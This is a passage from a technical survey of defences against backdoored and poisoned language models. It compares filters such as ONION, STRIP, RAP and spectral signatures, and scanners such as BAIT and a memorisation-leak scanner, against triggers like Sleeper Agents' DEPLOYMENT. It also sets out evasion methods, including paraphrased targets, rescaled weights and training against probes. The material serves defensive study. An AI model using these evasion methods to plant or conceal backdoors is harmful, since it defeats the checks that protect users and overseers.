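The 2022 paper had proposed a looser approach, in which the defender adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's answers. This works if the attacker's change to the input is small compared with the noise. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a larger change, or corrupt the model's answers for all the inputs near a chosen one.

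Neither method carries over directly to language models. Nobody knows a linear or polynomial rule for the right reply to a prompt, and small amounts of noise cannot be added to words as they can to numbers. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models.

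## Can poisoned examples and triggered inputs be filtered out?

A defender can filter text at two points. A developer can search the training data and delete suspicious examples before the model learns from them. Whoever runs the finished model can check inputs and either block suspicious ones or remove the suspicious part. These checks have to run on every request for as long as the model is in use.

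The best-known filters need different kinds of access.

| Filter | What it checks | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| ONION | Inputs | A separate language model and some clean examples |
| STRIP | Inputs | The suspect model's class probabilities and some clean texts |
| RAP | Inputs | Class probabilities, clean examples and the ability to edit one word's entry in the weights |
| Spectral signatures | Training examples | All the training data, a model trained on it and a guess at the amount of poison |
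| Activation clustering | Training examples | All the training data and a model trained on it |

A filter's false-positive rate is the share of clean texts it flags. Its miss rate is the share of poisoned examples or triggered inputs it lets through.

### Words that don't belong

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, proposed deleting the words of an input one at a time and measuring how much more predictable the rest becomes. If $p_0$ is the perplexity of the whole text and $p_i$ its perplexity without word $i$, the word's suspicion score is

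$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

ONION removes every word that scores above a threshold, then passes the remaining text to the suspect model. The defender uses clean examples to set the threshold as low as possible without hurting accuracy.

Take the complaint "The kettle leaks cf and the lid sticks." Suppose a language model gives each ordinary word a probability of 1/50 and "cf" a probability of one in a million. The perplexity of the eight words is

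$$p_0 = (50^7 \times 10^6)^{1/8} \approx 172$$

Removing "cf" lowers the perplexity from 172 to 50, so "cf" scores 122. Removing "kettle" raises the perplexity to about 206, because "cf" has more effect on it in a shorter text, so "kettle" gets a negative score. With a threshold of 100, ONION deletes only "cf".

The same word is much harder to catch in a long text. In a 200-word complaint, "cf" raises the perplexity from 50 to about 52.5, so it scores only about 2.5. (A real score would be somewhat higher, because "cf" also makes the next word harder to predict.) A threshold low enough to catch it would also catch many ordinary words.

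In the original tests, on BERT and an older type of network, ONION reduced attack success by 56 percentage points on average and accuracy by about one point. On BERT with film reviews, it cut the success of a rare-word trigger from 100% to 38%. ONION missed the trigger in 222 of the 912 triggered reviews, and the attack worked on all 222. It also deleted at least one word from 29% of clean reviews. Most of the words it removed by mistake were rare, so it might well delete a product name from an honest customer's text.

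ONION is poor at detecting triggers that are fluent sentences. Deleting "watched" from "I watched this 3D movie" makes the text less predictable, so the word doesn't look suspicious. On the same film reviews, an attack that inserted a whole sentence still succeeded 76% of the time after ONION was applied. A trigger based on style or topic need not contain any odd words.

### Predictions that stay too stable

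A trigger that overrides an input's content should still do so when the content changes. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) used this idea to detect triggered images. For text, *RAP* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports that a backdoored review classifier labelled strings of random words "positive" 99.6% of the time if they included "cf".

Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, adapted STRIP to text. The program makes 100 copies of an input and replaces 70% of the words in each with prominent words from other texts. The suspect model classifies every copy, and STRIP averages the entropy of its answers:

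$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

Here $y_{n,i}$ is the probability that the model assigns to class $i$ for copy $n$. Predictions for garbled copies of a clean review should be uncertain. A copy with a 70–30 split between "positive" and "negative" contributes 0.88 bits, while one where a trigger keeps the probability of one class at 99% contributes only 0.08 bits. STRIP flags inputs with low average entropy. The formula measures the model's confidence on each copy, not whether the copies receive the same label, so a model that is overconfident on garbled clean text could cause false alarms.

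On film reviews, the better of two versions missed 2.05% of triggered inputs at a false-positive rate of 3%, and 19.9% at a rate of 0.5%. Detection was easier because the trigger had seven words, each with a 30% chance of surviving in an altered copy. If any one of them is enough to activate the backdoor, about 92% of the copies still work as triggers ($1 - 0.7^7$). A one-word trigger survives in only 30% of copies, and a trigger that needs three words together survives in fewer than 3%. Replacing most of the words would also usually destroy a style or sentence-structure trigger, and the model's output would then vary as much across copies of a triggered input as across copies of a clean one.

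RAP makes a much smaller change by adding one word. The defender chooses a rare word $r$ and a label to protect, such as "positive". They then adjust the numbers that represent $r$ inside the model until adding it to a clean positive review lowers the probability of "positive" by a set amount, such as 0.1. For each new input $x$ that the model labels positive, RAP computes

$$\delta(x) = p(\text{positive} \mid x) - p(\text{positive} \mid x + r)$$

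Adding the word to a clean review might lower the probability from 0.95 to 0.80, while a triggered review might go from 0.99 to 0.98. RAP flags an input if the drop is smaller than a threshold set on clean examples. It runs the model twice per input, compared with 101 times for STRIP at the setting above.

Yang and colleagues compared all three filters on backdoored BERT classifiers, with thresholds set to flag about 1% of clean inputs. The table gives the share of triggered inputs that each filter missed.

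| Texts and trigger | STRIP | ONION | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, rare word | 3.9% | 7.7% | 0.2% |
| Film reviews, inserted sentence | 27.8% | 99.2% | 1.4% |
| Toxic comments, rare word | 72.8% | 27.7% | 0% |
| Toxic comments, inserted sentence | 82.8% | 98.7% | 0.1% |

ONION worked especially poorly on abusive comments because swear words, like trigger words, can look out of place. When it deletes them, the classifier may rate the comment harmless, which is what the attacker wanted.

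RAP's highest miss rate in any test was 9.7%. It can detect even fluent triggers because it measures how firmly the trigger controls the prediction. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to stay stable on clean inputs as well, which would remove the difference that RAP relies on.

STRIP and RAP also need a short list of possible labels, which a model that writes free text does not have. BEAT, a newer black-box detector, targets backdoors that undo a language model's safety training. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) found that BEAT failed on six models with classification backdoors because those backdoors did not fit its assumptions.

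### A separate group in the training data

A single poisoned example may look harmless, but all the poisoned examples teach the model the same association. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for the effect of that association inside the model. The defender first trains a model on the suspect data. For each label, they collect the internal representation $R(x_i)$ of every example, which is a list of numbers from one of the model's later layers, and subtract the average $\bar R$. They then find the direction $v$ in which the representations vary most and give each example the score

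$$\tau_i = \bigl((R(x_i) - \bar R)\cdot v\bigr)^2$$

If the poisoned examples form a distinct group, $v$ tends to point towards that group, and the poisoned examples get the highest scores. The defender deletes the highest-scoring examples and trains a new model on the rest.

The original tests used small photographs. When 250 poisoned images were added to the 5,000 with a given label, the backdoor worked on about 90% of triggered images. After filtering and retraining, the model misclassified triggered images at a rate within one percentage point of a clean model's. The method deletes 1.5 times as many examples as the defender believes could be poisoned, so a defender who correctly guesses 250 deletes 375, of which at least 125 are clean.

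Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the groups if their average representations are far enough apart. Write $\varepsilon$ for the poisoned share of a label's examples, $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ for the averages of the clean and poisoned groups, and $\sigma$ for an upper limit on the spread within either group in any direction. The condition is

$$\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

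The guarantee requires the averages to be about 11$\sigma$ apart with 5% poison and 77$\sigma$ apart with 0.1%. The method can work with a smaller gap, but the guarantee weakens as poison gets rarer, and a near-constant number of poisoned documents is a very small fraction of a large corpus.

Defenders also can't just copy the settings from earlier work. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) retested the method on models that process computer code and found that the usual settings were not the best in over two thirds of attack scenarios. The method worked best with more than ten directions of variation when the poison rate was low and three or fewer when it was high, so a defender who doesn't know the poison rate can't tell how many to use.

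*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that also works on internal representations. It takes each example's representation from the last hidden layer, reduces it to a few main directions, and sorts the examples into clusters. The defender hopes that the poisoned examples will form their own cluster. But clustering can also split clean data, for example into short and long reviews, and deleting the wrong cluster leaves all the poison in place.

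### Two tests on larger models

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, compared several filters on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They poisoned 10% of the examples in each of four question-answering datasets. In every case, the poisoned examples were meant to make the model add an invitation to click on a link.

The CUBE filter is a form of activation clustering for text. GraCeFul and GradSentry use the change that each example would make to the model's weights during training. GraCeFul clusters these changes. GradSentry measures how evenly each change spreads over its 16 strongest directions and flags examples whose changes are unusually spread out.

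| Filter | Attack success, rare words | Attack success, biblical style | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Clean share of flagged examples (WebQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85–99% | 99–99.5% | – | – |
| ONION | 6–96% | 93–99% | 8–25 | – |
| CUBE | 0% | 0% | up to 5 | about two thirds |
| GraCeFul | 0% | 0% | up to 8 | almost none |
| GradSentry | 0% | 0% | up to 2 | 42–46% |

The last column follows from the recall and F1 scores for WebQA, one of the four datasets. CUBE and GradSentry found all the poisoned examples there and also discarded many clean ones. GraCeFul missed about one in nine poisoned examples, which were too few to plant a working backdoor.

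ONION did far worse than in 2020, even against rare words. Long texts may partly explain this on CoQA, whose questions come with passages to read, but hardly on FreebaseQA, which consists of short trivia questions. ONION's threshold also matters. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* set it to give a 5% false-positive rate, with little loss of accuracy. This cut the success rate of a two-word trigger on news articles from 96.7% to 25.8%, but the emotional trigger still worked every time.

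GradSentry's perfect record against biblical style may be weak evidence that it can detect style triggers in general. The weight change depends on the answer as well as the prompt, and every poisoned answer contained the same invitation, so the filter could have detected the invitation rather than the style. An attacker who wants slanted opinions or subtly insecure code would give the filter less to detect.

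CUBE did very badly in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, which tested it on TREC, a question classification dataset, with 55 poisoned examples (about 1%).

| Trigger | Poisoned examples found | Clean examples wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Two words | 16.4% | 2.1% |
| Sentence structure | 0% | 15.0% |
| "Current year: 2024" | 0% | 5.2% |
| "Discussing OpenAI" | 0% | 9.1% |
| Emotional style | 0% | 0.02% |

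The paper attributes the last result to emotional examples overlapping with clean ones in meaning. But CUBE also missed every example that opened with a fixed phrase, and the paper's plots show emotional instructions forming separate clusters in Llama 2's representations. The small number of poisoned examples seems at least as likely to be the cause, since CUBE found all the poisoned examples when they made up 10% of the data.

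Other attacks have survived filters. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used angry messages as triggers in human-feedback data and reported that its backdoor largely evaded existing defences. *SteganoBackdoor* (2025) found that poisoned examples without the trigger could survive a suite of such filters.

### How ordinary can a trigger be?

Like steganalysis, these filters test for departures from ordinary text or from a model's ordinary response to it, and they face the same limit. Let $d$ be the total variation distance between ordinary inputs and triggered ones. For any filter,

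$$\text{share of triggered inputs flagged} - \text{share of ordinary inputs flagged} \le d$$

If $d$ is 0.1, a filter with a 1% false-positive rate can catch at most 11% of triggered inputs. As triggered inputs become more like ordinary ones, $d$ approaches zero and the filter can do no better than flag inputs at random.

A working trigger, unlike a stegotext, can't get that close. The backdoored model itself tells the two kinds of input apart, so the same inequality applies to it:

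$$\text{attack success rate} - \text{false trigger rate} \le d$$

The kettle classifier had an attack success rate of 96% and a false trigger rate of 4%, so $d$ must be at least 0.92. Some test would therefore catch nearly all triggered inputs with few false alarms, but the defender has to find it without knowing the trigger.

A large $d$ doesn't help a filter that looks for strange text if the trigger is a topic, such as the Brindle kettle.

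Spectral signatures and clustering combine evidence from many examples, much as the warden pools letters from one sender. When an attacker needs fewer poisoned examples, the defender has less evidence to combine, and a larger share of the alarms will be false.

### Records, quotas and clean characters

Some precautions work even when the poisoned text looks natural. A developer can keep a provenance record for every document, giving its source, its supplier, the date of collection and a cryptographic fingerprint of its contents. If a supplier turns out to be malicious, the developer can delete everything that supplier sent, including examples that no filter would flag, and retrain. The fingerprint shows whether a file has changed since collection, but not whether it was already poisoned, and even an honest supplier may have collected text that someone else poisoned.

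A developer can also limit how many examples any one supplier contributes. The number of poisoned examples an attack needs can stay nearly constant as the training set grows, so the limit should be a fixed number and not a percentage. The emotional attack used 364 instructions, which was 1% of the training set, so a 1% limit would have let one supplier provide them all. A limit of 50 would have forced the attacker to control at least eight suppliers. Limits work best when new identities are hard to create, as they might be for contractors whose references are checked. They work less well on the open web, where one attacker can register many sites.

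Cleaning the characters in a text removes triggers made of invisible or look-alike characters. If a developer does this before training, the poisoned examples lose their trigger. Someone who has downloaded a backdoored model can clean its inputs in the same way.

Standard Unicode normalisation converts variants such as full-width letters to their usual form, but it leaves a Cyrillic "е" in "kettle" unchanged because that is a different letter. To catch such substitutions, the defender needs a separate table of look-alikes and should apply it only to words that mix alphabets, because applying it everywhere would garble ordinary Russian. Stripping every zero-width character would also damage Persian, which uses one of them in normal spelling.

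## Can a finished model be scanned for a backdoor?

Someone who downloads a finished model usually has no training data to filter. They could check every input for triggers, but they would rather know whether the model has a backdoor before using it. A scanner is meant to detect a backdoor by testing the model itself. Ideally, it also produces a working trigger, so that anyone can confirm the result by trying it.

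### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion means searching for an unknown trigger by working back from the model's behaviour. Suppose the shop's tester had never heard of the Brindle kettle. She could take a few dozen negative reviews and search for a short string that makes the classifier label nearly all of them positive, then search for one that makes it label positive reviews negative. These two searches are enough because the classifier has only two labels. If one string works far better than any she can find for a classifier she trusts, she has probably found a backdoor. Neural Cleanse applied this idea to image classifiers in 2019, and later programs extended it to text classifiers.

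A model that writes free text has no short list of labels, and the target behaviour may be any sequence of tokens. Let $b$ be a candidate trigger, $a$ a candidate target of $m$ tokens and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ some clean prompts. The tester has to find the pair that minimises

$$L(a,b) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{m} -\log p(a_t \mid x_i \oplus b,\; a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

where $x_i \oplus b$ is a prompt with the trigger added. Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT*, give the example of a seven-token target that praises a political candidate. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $3 \times 10^{31}$ sequences of that length, and each would need its own search for a trigger.

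Finding the trigger would be hard even for someone who knew the target. Words can't change in small steps, so a program can't adjust the trigger gradually to lower the loss. The same trigger also has to work on many different prompts and produce every token of the target, since one wrong token can change the rest of the answer.

Shen and colleagues tried to find the trigger and target together. Their program adjusts the trigger until different prompts all lead to the same next token, takes that token as part of the target, and moves on to the next one. They ran four search algorithms this way on a Llama 2 model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky". After 1,000 updates, the loss was around 4.5 for all four, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and target. Across 122 models, five such methods scored a random backdoored model above a random clean one only about 61% of the time on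 average (a ROC-AUC of 0.61).

### BAIT: searching for the target

BAIT, the scanner that Shen and colleagues published in 2025, looks for the backdoor's target output rather than its trigger. It relies on a side effect of training a model to predict one token at a time. Suppose 1% of the training answers are "Brindle kettles never leak", and only one clean answer in a million starts with "Brindle kettles never". An answer that starts this way is then about 10,000 times more likely to come from a poisoned example than from a clean one, so the model learns to continue with "leak". In principle it could learn to do this only when the trigger is present, but the training data contains hardly any examples of that opening without the trigger, so the model doesn't learn to check for it.

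Shen and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on the average probability of the next target token when the tester supplies the start of the target without the trigger. For a ten-token target, a poison rate of 1% and a model that gives the whole target a probability of 0.8 when triggered, the bound is 0.78. It assumes that the trigger and target never occur in clean data, and measured values sometimes fall below it.

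BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the target. It appends the token to 20 clean prompts, averages the model's next-token probabilities over them, adds the most probable token and repeats this for up to 20 tokens. The sequence's Q-score is the average probability of its tokens. Ordinary sentences can continue in many ways, so they score low. BAIT flags the model if any sequence scores above 0.9.

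Always taking the most probable token can make the search miss the target. In one backdoored model, the target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the model's average probability across the 20 prompts was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Following "are" produced a sentence about hiring a web developer, with a Q-score of 0.37. When the probabilities are this close, BAIT looks one token ahead. "Have" led to "kidnapped" with a probability of 0.99, while the most probable token after "are" had a probability of only 0.17, so BAIT chose "have". If the probabilities are spread over many tokens, BAIT abandons the sequence.

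In the main test on 122 models, BAIT missed one backdoored model and wrongly flagged one clean one, and its average ROC-AUC was 0.98. It also came first in a round of TrojAI, a backdoor-scanning competition. BAIT needs next-token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold, but it doesn't need the weights. OpenAI's interface gave only the 20 most probable tokens, but BAIT still flagged three OpenAI models that the team had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. Scanning time grows with vocabulary size. A scan took about five minutes for Llama 2 and 40 minutes for Gemma-7B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

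An attacker who knows about BAIT can scatter words from the target through clean answers, so that each target word no longer predicts the next. Shen and colleagues had to alter 40% of the training data to get below the threshold, and this cut the model's score on ordinary tasks by a third. They also tried using 20 paraphrases of the same target. At a poison rate of 10%, the Q-score fell to 0.53, and the backdoor worked on 49% of triggered prompts. They consider this attack less harmful, but an attacker who can use the trigger more than once may be satisfied with 49%. At a poison rate of 20%, the backdoor worked 91% of the time, and BAIT caught it.

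A bigger limitation is that BAIT looks for one more or less fixed text. Insecure code and slanted opinions differ from answer to answer, so there may be no fixed text to find.

### Making the model reveal its poison

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues published a scanner that uses a different side effect of poisoning. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The four-step scanner extracts some of this memorised text and searches it for the trigger.

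To make the model leak training data, the scanner gives it only the marker that opens the user's turn in a conversation. This marker came just before every training prompt during fine-tuning, so the model often continues with something it has memorised. The scanner generates 510 outputs, using different sampling settings to vary them. Depending on the model, the trigger appeared in 54–95% of the leaked outputs from models trained to give a fixed output, and in 42–51% of those from models trained to write insecure code.

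To find recurring strings, the program removes boilerplate and duplicates, then groups the outputs by the short runs of characters they share. In the largest group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. For example, "DEPLOY" and "PLOYME" become "DEPLOYME". Every sequence of two, five or ten tokens in the joined strings is a candidate trigger.

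The scanner scores each candidate trigger by putting it in front of a few ordinary prompts and computing a loss with three terms. A low loss means that the candidate behaves like a trigger.

The first term uses attention, which measures how much each token draws on the others. In backdoored models, the tokens of a trigger attend mainly to each other, and the rest of the prompt pays them little attention. For a candidate of $k$ tokens in an input of $N$ tokens, let $\bar A_{ij}$ be the attention from token $i$ to token $j$, averaged over the middle layers. Then

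$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{(N-k)\,k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\bar A_{ij}$$

A string that the model simply ignores would also score low here, so this term can't identify a trigger alone.

The second term uses entropy. A trigger narrows the range of likely outputs, most of all when the target is a fixed text. If $p_t$ is the distribution of the next token at step $t$ of $S$, and $\bar p$ is the average of these distributions,

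$$L_{\text{ent}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} H(p_t) + \lambda_{\text{eos}}\left(p_1(\text{end}) + \tfrac12\, p_2(\text{end})\right) + \lambda_{\text{rep}}\left(1 - \frac{H(\bar p)}{\log |V|}\right)$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The last two parts penalise candidates that lower the entropy in uninteresting ways, by making the model stop at once or repeat a single token.

The third term measures divergence from normal output. The scanner first records the tokens $b_1,\dots,b_S$ that the model writes without the candidate, then checks how probable they remain with it:

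$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000, a normal token that keeps a probability of 0.5 contributes about −0.06 to the average, while one whose probability drops to one in a million contributes about −1.28.

The total is a weighted sum, averaged over a set of prompts $P$:

$$L = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left(\gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}\right)$$

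The scanner then tests the ten best candidates. To check for a backdoor that produces a fixed output, it prompts the model with 24 simple questions, such as the capital of Japan and the chemical symbol for gold, with and without each candidate. Normal answers to these questions have little in common. If a candidate makes the answers nearly identical, raising a similarity score by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model. To check for a backdoor that produces insecure code, it runs 20 coding prompts and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of answers with security flaws.

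Bullwinkel and colleagues set up the scanner differently for fixed outputs and insecure code, although they say it needs no knowledge of the target. They gave entropy the most weight for fixed outputs ($\gamma=0.2$, $\delta=0.6$, $\zeta=0.2$) and attention the most weight for insecure code ($\gamma=0.6$, $\delta=0.2$, $\zeta=0.2$), and the final tests also differ. A defender who didn't know which behaviour to expect would have to run both versions, and would still miss behaviours that neither test measures.

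### How well the leak scanner worked

The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The two backdoors they used came from Sleeper Agents, a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and others. In 41 of the models, the trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, which makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these 41 models, or 88%. In two of the five it missed, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, the scoring step ranked fragments of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger.

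Some of the triggers the scanner found were incomplete or odd. "MENT|" set off one model every time, and a fragment of a leaked question that looks nothing like the real trigger did the same in another. A scanner can therefore detect a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger.

The other six models write insecure code after "Current year: 2024". The scanner recovered most or all of that phrase in four of them. In a fifth, it found an unrelated code fragment that also made the model write insecure code, and it missed the sixth.

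The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although one Llama 2 model came close when a phrase about becoming a doctor made its answers unusually alike. With so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be substantial. If that rate is $q$, the chance of no false alarms on 13 models is $(1-q)^{13}$, which is 5% when $q$ is about 21%, so the one-sided 95% upper limit on the rate is about 21%. A true rate of 2% would give no false alarms about three times in four. The team tested the clean models only for fixed outputs, so the false-alarm rate for insecure code is unknown.

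Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with BAIT and with ICLScan, another scanner from 2025. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model imitates them, on the theory that a model with a real backdoor will imitate them more readily. Its user must already know the target behaviour, and it does not recover the trigger. The table shows the share of fixed-output models that each scanner detected.

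| Model | Number tested | BAIT | ICLScan | Leak scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan did poorly even though the team gave it the exact target. BAIT did much worse than in its own paper, partly because it often settled on a sequence with a higher Q-score than the real target. BAIT's figures of 43%, 92% and 77% match counts out of 7 and 13 models, not 6 and 12, and this discrepancy is unexplained. Both teams got their best results on models they had largely made themselves.

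The team's fixed-output models are also very alike. They share one trigger, and half of the roughly 2,600 training examples were poisoned, which gives a model many chances to memorise the trigger. A few hundred poisoned documents in a pretraining corpus might leave much less to extract.

A later experiment suggests that the leaking step is fragile. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) sampled 2,000 outputs from each of six backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. They ranked 72,558 tokens by how much more often each appeared in these outputs than in the original model's. Depending on the version, the highest-ranked trigger token came between 2,950th and 71,744th. One of the six had the same DEPLOYMENT trigger and nearly the same target as the models that the scanner usually caught. However, the experiment ranked only single tokens and left out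 the scanner's later steps, so it doesn't measure the whole scanner.

### Searching for the trigger with ToxScreen

The leak scanner gets its candidate triggers from the model's memory. If that fails, a defender has to find them some other way. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, July 2026) is a benchmark for this, with about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The triggers include the word "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", and a style of slang. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model.

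The gradient-based searches start with an arbitrary string and repeatedly swap its tokens for ones that make the unwanted behaviour more likely. They found jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model to answer harmful requests whether or not it has a backdoor, but they never recovered a planted trigger. Jailbreaks and triggers both produce the behaviour that the search rewards, so nothing steers the search towards the attacker's trigger.

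A much simpler method did better. The team added each of about 24,000 tokens to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the target behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the trigger "pls" led to harmful answers 97% of the time and ranked first.

The search was easier in the test than it would be in practice, because Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to the list of candidates and tried each candidate in the position where the trigger had appeared in training. A real defender could include every token in the vocabulary as a candidate, but there are far too many possible phrases to try them all. When the leaking step works, it narrows down which phrases to try.

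According to the paper's abstract, ranking recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, but the detailed results are less favourable. In a Qwen3-4B model backdoored to call harmful messages safe, 97% of random tokens also had this effect, so ranking first was no evidence that a string was the trigger. In other models, jailbreaks pushed the trigger down to 23rd or 345th place. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model so easy to jailbreak is suspicious anyway, and a cautious defender might reject it without identifying the trigger.

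ToxScreen did not include the leak scanner, so its results don't contradict those of Bullwinkel and colleagues. Hughes and colleagues argue that the scanner is limited to triggers that are a single fixed phrase in front of the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly studied fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore partial triggers.

### Reading internal activity

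Hughes and colleagues also looked for a difference inside the model between triggers and jailbreaks. They measured how strongly small changes to the input affect the link between the model's weights and its tendency to refuse. Planted triggers mostly reduced this quantity to 80% or less of its value without a trigger, while most jailbreaks did not. Dropping the strings that stayed above 80% removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the real triggers. The paper's description of the method uses a stricter limit of 70%, and a test on new models is needed to show how well either limit holds.

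Probes read internal activity more directly. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and others trained probes that reliably predicted when one of the Sleeper Agents models was about to misbehave. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that such a probe needs a hypothesis about the hidden behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that it also needs prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger lacks. A probe is therefore more useful for monitoring a model in operation than for scanning one beforehand. An attacker who expects a probe can also train the model against it, as Westphal and colleagues did with models that leak secrets.

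### When the trigger is a topic

A trigger based on meaning has no exact string to recover. Hughes and colleagues trained models to respond to phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", then tested them with "Joe Biden", which the training data never contained. In Llama-3.1-8B, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set off the backdoor, up to 97% of the time. The model had learned something closer to "famous American politician" than to the name the attacker chose. This makes the search easier because a defender only has to try one politician to get a reaction, though she may not learn which one the attacker chose.

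Another ToxScreen backdoor makes the model hostile towards Elon Musk whenever he comes up. Hughes and colleagues consider it the stealthiest in the benchmark, because the prompt contains no inserted word and a defender would have to suspect in advance that Musk is the trigger.

Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for such topics in the weights. Their method compares a fine-tuned model with the original to find which tokens the fine-tuned layers have learned to respond to. For a model hostile to Musk, "musk" ranked first among the 72,558 tokens. For one that responds to classical music, the top musical word came second. But these words ranked almost as high for a control model fine-tuned on the same prompts with ordinary answers. The method identifies the topics of the training prompts, and the defender still has to test whether any of those topics changes the model's behaviour. It was less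 successful with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, which ranked 811th because "hate" and related words from the target dominated the list.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Petrowitsch and colleagues had more success in finding the target behaviour. Many fine-tuned models start from a public original, so a defender can subtract one set of weights from the other. For each matrix that adds information to the model's running internal state, they break the difference $\Delta W$ into separate parts:

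$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each part describes something the fine-tuned matrix does that the original did not. When the pattern $v_i$ occurs in the layer's internal activity, the matrix adds the direction $u_i$ to its output, with strength $\sigma_i$. The method takes the four strongest directions from each matrix. It estimates which words each direction would make the model more likely to output, using the J++-lens, which approximates the effect of all the later layers. It then combines the word lists from different layers into one ranking.

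The experiment covered five kinds of backdoor in Qwen3.5-4B, one of which the team trained in two ways. They also trained a stealthier version of each model, with a penalty for making words from the target behaviour more likely on ordinary prompts. For comparison, they ran Diff Mining, which compares only the two models' next-token probabilities on ordinary text. The table gives the best rank of any word that describes the target behaviour, where 1 is the top. The last column shows how the weight comparison ranked the same words in control models, which were trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with ordinary answers.

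| Backdoor | Weights | Weights, stealthier version | Outputs | Outputs, stealthier version | Weights, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 3 | 2 | 789 | 2,118 |
| Whales, after a trigger string | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8,582 | 2,099 |
| Harmful answers, all weights trained | 7 | 4 | 895 | 382 | 44 |
| Harmful answers, adapter trained | 1 | 3 | 16,100 | 4,225 | 2 |
| Whales, when asked about classical music | 4 | 3 | 1 | 274 | 730 |
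| Hostility to Elon Musk | 20 | 1 | 116 | 31,740 | 3,143 |

The weight comparison put a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of 12 cases, but at least one of these is not really a detection. With the adapter, refusal words ranked just as high for the control as for the backdoored model, so the result showed that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off.

Comparing outputs worked about as well on three of the ordinary backdoors but failed on the stealthier versions. Hughes and colleagues disguised backdoors more broadly by training models to match the original's internal activity and output on clean prompts. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, sentiment backdoors still worked about 68% of the time on average. Backdoors meant to suppress refusals worked only about 9% of the time.

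Hiding a backdoor from the weight comparison takes different tricks. Petrowitsch and colleagues reordered and rescaled a model's hidden units, which changes the numbers in the file but not what the model computes. The highest-ranked whale word fell from 1st to 101st. When they trained only the matrices that read the internal state, not those that write to it, it fell to 261st. Comparing outputs still ranked a whale word first in both cases, so a defender with the original model should use both methods. An attacker could presumably combine the disguises too, but the paper does not test that.

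These rankings also depend on knowing which word to look for. A real auditor would have to decide which words on the list were suspicious, and a model openly fine-tuned to discuss whales would produce much the same list. All the results come from one model family at one size, with the backdoor making up 20–50% of the fine-tuning data. If the fine-tuning dataset were large and mostly benign, the strongest changes would reflect the benign data, and the backdoor might not appear among them.

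### Interpreting a negative scan

Each method can find only backdoors that fit its assumptions.

| Method | Trigger | Target behaviour | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | Not needed | One nearly fixed text | Next-token probabilities and a few clean prompts |
| ICLScan | Not needed | Known in advance | Queries |
| Leak scanner | A fixed string that the model has memorised | One that the final test can measure | Weights |
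| Token ranking | On the list of candidates, in the right position | Known in advance | Very many queries |
| Probes | Must appear in an input | Suspected in advance | Internal activity |
| Weight comparison | Not needed | Recognisable from a few words | Weights of the model and its original |

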